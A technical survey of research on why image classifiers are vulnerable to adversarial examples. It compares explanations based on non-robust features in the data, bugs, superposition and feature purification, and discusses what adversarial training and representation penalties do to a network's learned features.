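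With targets drawn at random, the new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. A second experiment used a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that every dog is labeled "frog". This rule consistently pairs visible features with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would call dogs frogs. The new network nevertheless gave 43.7% of test pictures their true label and only 16.2% the shifted one. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

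The results reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. Under the fixed rule, a new network trained on the perturbed pictures gave 65.5% of test pictures the shifted label and 5.8% the true one. Evidently, perturbations made with a standard network carry information about real photographs of the target class that perturbations made with a robust network lack.

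If different networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack on one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures and found that attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from those pictures.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In the random-target experiment, a perturbation towards "frog" might add faint but visibly frog-like features, and the new network might learn from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled data. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule experiment, because any faint frog-like features would have to compete with a clearly visible dog.

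The definition of a non-robust feature is also very broad. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing Goh, that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one meets their definition. The sum predicts the label and an attacker can reverse its prediction, even though the fragile feature alone predicts nothing. They reply that the new networks could not have learned to classify real photographs from such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data.

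Nakkiran's main contribution was a way to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Each step of the attack lowers the target network's loss on the wrong label and the average loss of ten other networks on the right label. The resulting examples fool the target network but not the other ten. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

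Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on the new examples gave 2.5% of test pictures their true label and 75.9% the shifted one, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed. With ordinary PGD examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so visible features had more influence there too in this replication. With an ℓ2 budget, they had slightly less influence than non-robust features, with 33.2% of pictures given their true label and 27.3% the shifted one. The network still learned from non-robust features in both of these cases, but whether those features outweigh visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack.

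Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in it, where overfitting to wrong labels caused the fragility. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was robust after a single pass through the data. After it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, it failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01.

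In a reply printed with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are partly responsible, so fixing the "bugs" would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that the examples that did not transfer between models were the same ones that models learned nothing useful from in training, as their theory predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a flaw specific to one set of weights.

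### Useful to whom?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a pattern is really useful just because a classifier can learn from it. A meaningless mark stamped on every picture of one class would also pass that test. They reason that a real feature should help networks that learn in other ways, as edges and colours do.

They therefore trained encoders on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three, which use no labels, were contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then trained a linear head on each encoder and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791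 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues, who used only training with labels, had found almost the same accuracy for the two kinds of training set, 85.4% and 87.7%.

Adversarial examples showed the same divide. They transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular learning method.

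This doesn't refute the mislabelling experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires only that a pattern predict the label of a new photograph, which it may do even if it doesn't help fill in a hidden patch. But it weakens the claim that the fragility lies in the data. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the three kinds of encoder trained without labels, and these transferred poorly as well. If each way of learning finds its own fragile patterns in the same photographs, then which patterns are learned depends in large part on the method.

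They also challenged the other half of the original evidence, the "robust" training set. Under AutoAttack, a standard network trained on such a set kept at most 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The first figure is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, so the disagreement is mostly about how much accuracy a network must keep under attack to count as robust. The encoders trained without labels did much worse. With contrastive learning, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 0.2%. Filtering the data evidently gives a supervised network a little robustness and the others almost none, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the network itself.

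### More features than dimensions

The second explanation begins with how networks store features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction. A layer with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to store many more than n features. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

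"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When most features were present in every input, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

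Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so their overlap, the cosine of the angle, is 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, each of its two neighbours also appears to be present, with strength 0.31. The two remaining features get a value of −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. The network can also remove the false 0.31 by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU.

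In general, let each feature i have activation a_i and a direction v_i of length 1. The representation is the sum of all the active features, h = Σ a_i v_i. To read feature j, the next layer projects h onto v_j. Since v_j · v_j = 1, the result is

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference. On ordinary inputs most a_i are zero and the sum stays small, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose feature j is absent and 200 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of the 200 by 0.02, each adds 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the readout of j, for a total of 0.4. If the changes had random signs, the typical total would be about 0.002 × √200, or 0.03. A network that subtracts 0.1 to suppress everyday interference would remove all the random total but only a quarter of the attack.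 If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead of raising them.

This is the same arithmetic by which thousands of tiny pixel changes can change a linear classifier's prediction, with hidden features in place of pixels. It also explains why the weights are exploitable, since a network that stores more features than it has dimensions must give some of them a weight in the readout of others.

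Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the number of features per dimension rose. They called the evidence for this link preliminary and were unsure how far it applied to real networks.

### Changing one to see whether the other follows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. A network stores more features when the features are sparser, so they varied sparsity to control superposition. They trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels and attacked each with perturbations limited to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 norm. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

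Gorton and Lewis then trained networks with the same settings on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared directly, the standard network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as their number.

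Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on a standard ResNet-18 and on three adversarially trained ones with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many directions and is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. Its reconstruction error should be higher when the layer has more features in superposition. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the error was lower for the more robust networks.

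Robustness could lower this error without reducing superposition, although they could think of no other way. A robust encoder may ignore more of the image, and activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean pictures activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, while pictures altered by PGD activated 351. A one-step attack raised the number only to 128. This fits the idea that a strong attack acts on many features at once. However, the altered pictures are unlike those an autoencoder is normally trained on, and it might need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation.

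Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their evidence from real networks is incomplete. They could change a network's robustness and measure a proxy for superposition, but they had no way to change superposition and measure the effect on robustness.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues controlled some of the superposition in an image classifier by narrowing the layer just before the head. They began with an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers, each number counts as evidence for exactly one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the correct label depends only on these totals, they could recompute it after every attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

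For this network, one can derive the best attack from the weights. Let W be the matrix that maps the input to the bottleneck, and let w_s and w_t be the head's weight vectors for the true class and the attacker's target. A change δ in the input raises the target's lead by (w_t − w_s) · Wδ. Among all changes of a given length, the one that raises it most points along

$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

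The attacker therefore changes each input number according to how its direction in the bottleneck overlaps with w_t − w_s. If all the directions were at right angles, the attacker would change only the evidence for the two classes involved. When directions overlap, changing the evidence for classes unrelated to either also helps the attacker.

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. A close match is expected, because PGD follows the gradient and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the lead. The tests in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the geometry are more informative.

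When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight.

They also controlled how similar the geometry was across networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, each training run produced a different arrangement of features, and only 5% of attacks on one network succeeded on another. When they made pairs of classes tend to appear together, 33% transferred. When they linked all the classes in a ring, so that each tended to appear with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared patterns in the data. In these experiments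 the data also matter, but because they determine how the features overlap.

In an experiment on real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the head of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Suppose an attack changes the network's prediction from "truck" to "car". The overlaps in the head predict how the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes will change, for instance that "ship" will rise and "horse" will fall. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, 0.81 with three dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten, where every class can have its own dimension. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can have a similar effect without a deliberate bottleneck. When it was strengthened, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from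 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show that the overlaps shape the attack, but not that they make it possible. At a budget of only 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. Over the same range, accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50% to 77%, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the fragility is not just a lack of capacity. But the figures are also evidence against superposition in the head as the main cause, since a network with room for all ten classes was almost as fragile as one without. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the method cannot yet measure it because the features there have no known labels.

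Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in networks with plenty of capacity that may be something other than superposition.

### Is the fragility in the data or in the encoding?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that whether a pattern is robust depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network, where its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in another, where it overlaps with them.

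Each explanation has a supporting result that is hard to account for under the other. In the artificial task, every number is valid evidence for one class, yet the network is robust with a wide bottleneck and fragile with a narrow one, which is difficult to attribute to the data. But if adversarial perturbations were only interference inside one network, it is not obvious why a new network could learn from them to recognise real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, which a new network can learn, but they did not test this interpretation.

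The two explanations can also work together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. On this view, adversarial training discards the fragile features, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

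The set-up makes that outcome likely, however. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the error from dropping a feature grows with the square of its size, so dropping a weak one adds very little error. The experiment's settings also imply an attacker's budget of roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. And the network only had to reconstruct its input, so the weak features did not predict a label, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features are worth keeping because they do.

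The explanations differ most over how much accuracy a network should lose by becoming robust. If the fragility is in the data, a robust network has to ignore patterns that predict the label, and it will be less accurate wherever the remaining features cannot make up for them. A simple statistical model makes this trade-off exact. A larger network would not recover the loss, because the network already has the capacity to learn these patterns but cannot use them safely. The loss isn't inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-feature example in which the robust feature alone separates the classes perfectly. Standard training still uses the fragile feature, while adversarial training finds a classifier that is fully accurate and fully robust.

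If the fragility comes from how a network encodes features, making the network robust reduces how many features it can represent. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, and Gorton and Lewis conclude that a robust network must give up that advantage, a trade-off they call fundamental and unavoidable. That follows from their account for a network of fixed size, but the account also implies that adding dimensions could restore the accuracy, since 100 features fit into 100 units with no overlap. Stevinson and colleagues doubt that this happens automatically as networks grow, because larger networks trained on broad data also learn more features. Widening an adversarially trained network while keeping the dataset fixed could test whether overlap is the main problem. If it is, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink steadily as the network widens. If the main problem is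 instead the patterns in the photographs, some of the loss should remain at any width.

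## What does adversarial training change in a representation?

Under adversarial training, a network gains nothing from a pattern that the attacker can reverse. A linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows the effect exactly. The attacker's best change lowers the lead of the correct answer from y(w · x) to

$$y\,(w\cdot x)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Each unit of weight on a pixel lets an attacker reduce the lead by ε, whatever the pixel shows. If the budget ε is 8 brightness levels, a unit of weight on the faint texture from the earlier example, which is 2 levels deep, adds 2 levels to the lead but lets the attacker subtract 8, so training pushes that weight towards zero. A unit of weight on an ear that stands out by 60 levels adds 60, and the attacker can still subtract only 8.

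In a deep network, adversarial training also affects the encoder. For a small budget ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. That gradient is the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to the representation and the derivative of the representation with respect to the pixels. Training can shrink it by making the encoder respond less to small changes in the pixels, or by making the head stop using the features that still respond. A robust network may therefore keep some fragile features that its head doesn't use.

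### Turning a representation back into a picture

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues looked at what the encoder still responds to in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They trained two ResNet-50 networks on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, one in the standard way and one adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They then tried to recover a target picture x₂ from its representation R(x₂), the output of the layer before the head. Starting from an unrelated picture x₁, or from noise, they adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

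$$\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With the robust network, the resulting image resembled the target. It showed the same kind of animal in a similar arrangement, though the pixels differed. With the standard network, the search also matched the target's representation closely, but the result usually still looked like the starting image, as in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers and the picture has 150,528, so almost any representation matches many different pictures, and gradient descent finds one that is easy to reach. A faint noise-like change is enough to match the target's representation in a standard network. Faint changes barely move a robust network's representation, so the picture has to gain the target's visible features. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the length of δ, the robust network's representation came close to the target's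 only when the limit was far above the training budget of 3.

The failure with the standard network means that a picture without the animal can have the same representation as a picture with it. The representation still holds enough information about the animal for the network to label 98.0% of test pictures correctly, compared with 92.4% for the robust network.

The robust encoder also worked on images from classes outside the nine it was trained on, which suggests that its features are not just templates for those classes. Engstrom and colleagues could also blend two photographs by averaging their representations and inverting the result, without the double image that comes from averaging pixels.

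They next altered pictures to raise a single number in the representation as far as possible. In the robust network this produced recognisable patterns, and the same number gave the same pattern from different starting pictures. The test photographs that raised that number most also contained the pattern. By stopping early, they could add stripes or red limbs to an animal and leave the rest of the picture intact. The standard network mostly gave meaningless textures. Researchers who visualise standard networks usually add a penalty that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network.

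These comparisons rest mainly on looking at the pictures. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested a similar procedure on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted noise until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph, then asked people to sort the resulting pictures into 16 categories. People performed near chance on pictures matched at the last layers of standard networks. Adversarial training made such pictures easier to recognise in every network they tried, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-layer pictures from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

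### Why the gradients look like objects

The searches above follow gradients with respect to the pixels. Drawn as a picture, the gradient of a class score looks like noise for a standard network and like a rough sketch of the object for a robust one. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found such sketches under randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have object-like gradients made them significantly more robust.

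Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Real pictures fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small step along the surface gives another plausible picture, and a step off it adds something like static. Any gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it. For small random noise u, the change in an output f is about ∇f · u, and so

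$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from static, and the right side is the share of its gradient that looks like static. If a network is insensitive to static, its gradient must lie along the surface, so it can contain only changes that real pictures undergo.

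An attacker may push in any direction, so it is less obvious why robust training should remove the off-surface part first. Srinivas and colleagues argue from a simpler method that penalises the squared length of the gradient. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs, so the penalty competes with the classification loss there. Off the surface there are no training pictures, so the network can lose its sensitivity without increasing that loss.

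Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and standard accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like objects at intermediate training strengths, judged by comparing them with a diffusion model's estimate of which pixel changes make a picture more probable. Srinivas and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way, and they had to estimate the surface with an auto-encoder.

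If they are right, some robustness should be possible with almost no loss of accuracy. But the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe differ between real photographs of different classes, so these features presumably lie along the surface, where robustness reduces accuracy.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove for a simple network that standard training contaminates good features and that adversarial training cleans them. Their inputs follow a sparse coding model,

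$$x = Mz+\xi .$$

The d columns of M are patterns at right angles to each other, z gives the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d strengths are non-zero in any input, with k below √d. The label is the sign of w* · z, a weighted sum of the strengths with weights of similar size.

The ideal network would have a neuron for each pattern and a threshold that sets weak responses to zero. Standard training comes close. Leaving out constants, the weights of a typical successful neuron are

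$$w_i\;\approx\;M_j\;+\;\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

The first term is the pure pattern. The second is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, which contains a small amount of every other pattern.

Suppose an input contains 400 of a million possible patterns, each with strength 0.05, so the input has length 1. Let every w* be +1 or −1, with one neuron per pattern. A typical score is then about 1 in size. The mixture has a million components of size 0.0004, so its length is 0.4. On an ordinary input these components mostly cancel, and the mixture changes a neuron's reading by about 0.0004, which is under 1% of the 0.05 signal from its pattern.

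An attacker who adds a perturbation of length 0.01 along the mixture shifts each neuron's reading by 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Because the 400 active neurons all shift the same way, the score moves by 1.6, enough to reverse a typical answer. Without the mixture, the attacker's best option would be to spread the same length over the 400 patterns present, which moves the score by only 0.2.

Gradient descent moves weights in any direction that correlates with the label on average. The sum of all the patterns, weighted by w*, correlates with the label in this way, so each step adds a little of this mixture to every neuron. Standard training does not remove the mixture because ordinary inputs barely overlap with it, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that even unlimited data would not help. The mixture's direction depends on the data and not on the random starting weights, so an attack on one such network also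 works on another.

Attacked inputs overlap with the mixture, so adversarial training removes it. By the theorem, the total change to the weights is small compared with the weights themselves. The resulting network withstands any perturbation up to a certain ℓ2 length, even if it was trained against only a one-step attack. The neurons' activation threshold matters because linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials can't be made robust on some data of this kind, no matter how they are trained.

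This bears on the dispute over superposition. Crowding cannot explain why a neuron here responds to patterns other than its own, because the patterns are orthogonal and the space has a dimension for each. A network that stays fragile with a wide bottleneck, as Stevinson and colleagues' did with its widest, might have mixed its features even though it had room to keep them separate.

The proof applies only to a network with one hidden layer, symmetric neurons, fixed output weights, and thresholds that rise on a schedule set by hand. It also assumes that adversarial training starts from a network that has already had standard training, although in practice it usually starts from random weights. On CIFAR-10, the starting point made little difference. Against an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy when adversarial training started from standard-trained weights and 45.7%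 when it started from random ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in real networks. They froze the early layers of a robust ResNet-34 and trained the later layers first with standard training, then adversarially. Most neurons in the layer they examined kept weights strongly correlated with those from before adversarial training, and the images that activated them most became cleaner. However, they stopped adversarial training once accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because neurons may drift much further if training continues, and this choice favours finding a small change.

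A larger difficulty is that the theorem doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. In the theorem, the mixture is useless on ordinary inputs, and the network is almost perfectly accurate before and after adversarial training removes it. But the real ResNet-34's standard accuracy fell from 93.9% to 73.7% with adversarial training at 8/255, so the training must have done something besides remove useless traces.

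A later theory, in Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), allows for a bigger change. It divides each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one. Standard training mainly learns the weak features because there are so many of them. Adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. Under purification, by contrast, it neither learns new robust features nor discards old ones. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different data. Li and Li's is closer to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but its robust features are enough to classify clean inputs, so it doesn't explain the lost accuracy either.

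### Are robust representations human-like?

Engstrom and colleagues describe robust features as more aligned with human perception. Some of the best evidence comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which used networks to design changes to photographs and then showed the altered photographs to people. Changes with an ℓ2 length of 30 altered about 90% of people's answers in a nine-way task when they were designed with a robust network, but had almost no effect when designed with a standard one. Changes designed with the robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This suggests that people and robust networks are sensitive to some of the same changes, although people typically needed changes about twice as large.

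Comparisons with recordings from monkeys are less favourable to adversarial training. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured whether the same pictures are easy or hard for two visual systems to tell apart. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in each system's activity that best separates the two categories, then correlated the pictures' positions along one system's direction with their positions along the other's. Two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. For 43 standard ImageNet networks, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and adversarial training did not raise it. Adversarial training did make the networks much more similar to one another, so they may be converging on a solution different from the monkeys'.

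The most direct test is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). People saw pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed and judged which network was right. The study used four networks, ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%.

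Reznik and colleagues gave each of two networks a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the inputs of BigGAN, a picture generator, for an image that each network would assign to its own target with high probability. The generator kept the images object-like, whereas earlier searches over raw pixels had often produced pictures that people could not recognise. They made three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two target classes and rating their confidence.

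| Agreement with individual participants' choices | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures built against it | 48.6–51.3 |
| Majority of the other participants, same pictures | 85.0–86.8 |
| The four networks, on pictures built against others | 64.6–72.0 |
| Seventeen further robust networks, average | 67.3 |
| One participant with another, average | 81.3 |

Guessing by participants does not explain the disagreement, because the networks agreed with people only 45% to 55% of the time even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer. When the networks' and participants' confidence was taken into account, there was a weak positive relationship for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and no significant one for the other two networks.

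The average over the four networks in the first row of the table had to be about 50%, however people answered, because the two networks behind each picture always give opposite answers and each participant agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still show whether one network matched people better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on pictures built against it. None of the four came close with real participants, which is strong evidence that all four networks' boundaries between these classes differ from people's.

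Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which robust networks and people disagree, so the near-chance scores do not measure how often the two disagree on ordinary photographs. The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures. These networks still agreed with people 14 points less than people agreed with each other. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since a picture that misleads one robust network may well mislead others.

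The results also do not refute the claim that adversarial training makes networks *more* human-like, because the experiment included no standard networks for comparison. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. The results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, since a network can share many of people's sensitivities and still put a decision boundary in the wrong place. The networks did not fail at what they were trained to do, because adversarial training at 4/255 only trains them to give stable answers very close to real photographs, and the generated pictures could be far from any photograph.

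More robustness of the same kind may not bring networks closer to human perception. Among the 17 networks, accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with human agreement. Seventeen is too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the robustness of 25 adversarially trained networks and how well people recognised their matched pictures.

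## Can hidden features be made robust by direct constraints?

Adversarial training penalises wrong answers under attack, so it shapes the network's hidden features only indirectly. Many researchers have tried to shape them directly by adding a penalty on the representation to the classification loss. If such a penalty worked without attacks during training, training a robust network would require much less computation.

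### Limiting what the representation holds

The variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds noise to the representation and charges the encoder for the information that gets through. The encoder gives each feature a mean μ(x) and a variance, and the head receives a random sample z from that distribution. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

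The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second measures how far the distribution of z for this picture is from a fixed distribution r, usually a standard normal, and β sets its weight. This is meant to make the encoder drop details it doesn't need and let the noise mask small changes in the details it keeps.

However, the penalty does not depend on how easily an attacker can change a feature. With a variance of 1, the penalty for each feature is μ²/2, where μ is its mean. A feature with a mean of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs therefore adds 0.5 nats, whether it responds to ear shape or to the faint texture from the earlier example. Since the penalty is the same, training favors the texture, which predicts the label more often. The worst-case information of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures only the information that remains after an attack. RobustBench lists no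 information bottleneck model in its CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks.

### Pushing the classes apart

The overlap argument suggests another approach, which is to train the encoder to leave wide gaps between classes. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave each of the k classes a learned centre w_c and added this penalty for a picture with representation f and label y:

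$$\|f-w_y\|-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c\ne y}\big(\|f-w_c\|+\|w_y-w_c\|\big).$$

The first term pulls the picture towards the centre of its own class. The others push the picture and that centre away from the centres of other classes. With this penalty at three depths of a ResNet-110 and no adversarial training, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.5% on clean pictures and 27.2% under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. The same network trained with cross-entropy alone had 0.01% accuracy under attack. Adding adversarial training to the penalty raised clean accuracy to 91.9% and accuracy under attack to 46.7%.

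Mustafa and colleagues correctly state the condition for a guarantee: the gap between classes must be more than twice the furthest that any permitted change can move a representation. But without adversarial training, the penalty uses only unmodified pictures, so it widens the gap without limiting how far a representation can move. Suppose a picture lies 1 unit from its own centre, all other centres are 10 units away from both, and an attacker can move the representation by 8 units. The penalty is 1 − (10 + 10) = −19. Multiplying every feature and centre by ten improves the penalty to −190, but the attacker can now move the representation by 80 units, so the network is as fragile as before.

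The same two quantities appear in Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest cluster centre. For two centres μ₁ and μ₂, they prove that a picture assigned to μ₁ keeps its label under any perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\|f-\mu_2\|^2-\|f-\mu_1\|^2}{2\,\mathcal{L}\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|}.$$

Here 𝓛 is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can move per unit of change in the input. The right-hand side is the distance from f to the boundary halfway between the centres, divided by 𝓛. If the centres are 10 apart and f lies on the line between them, 1 from its own centre, that distance is 4. The picture is then safe from changes of length up to 2 if 𝓛 is 2, but only up to 0.04 if 𝓛 is 100.

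Their method, ClusTR, trains only the numerator. It first trains a network in the standard way, then fine-tunes it with a clustering loss called the Magnet loss:

$$\Big[\alpha+\frac{d_y^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sum_{c}e^{-d_c^2/2\sigma^2}\Big]_+ ,$$

where d_y is the distance to the nearest centre of the correct class, the d_c are distances to the centres of other classes, and σ² is the average squared distance between training pictures and their own centres. The bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero, so a picture that is already well separated adds no loss. ClusTR alone scored 47.8% under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. A version with one-step adversarial training reached 91.0% standard accuracy and 74.0% under the same attack.

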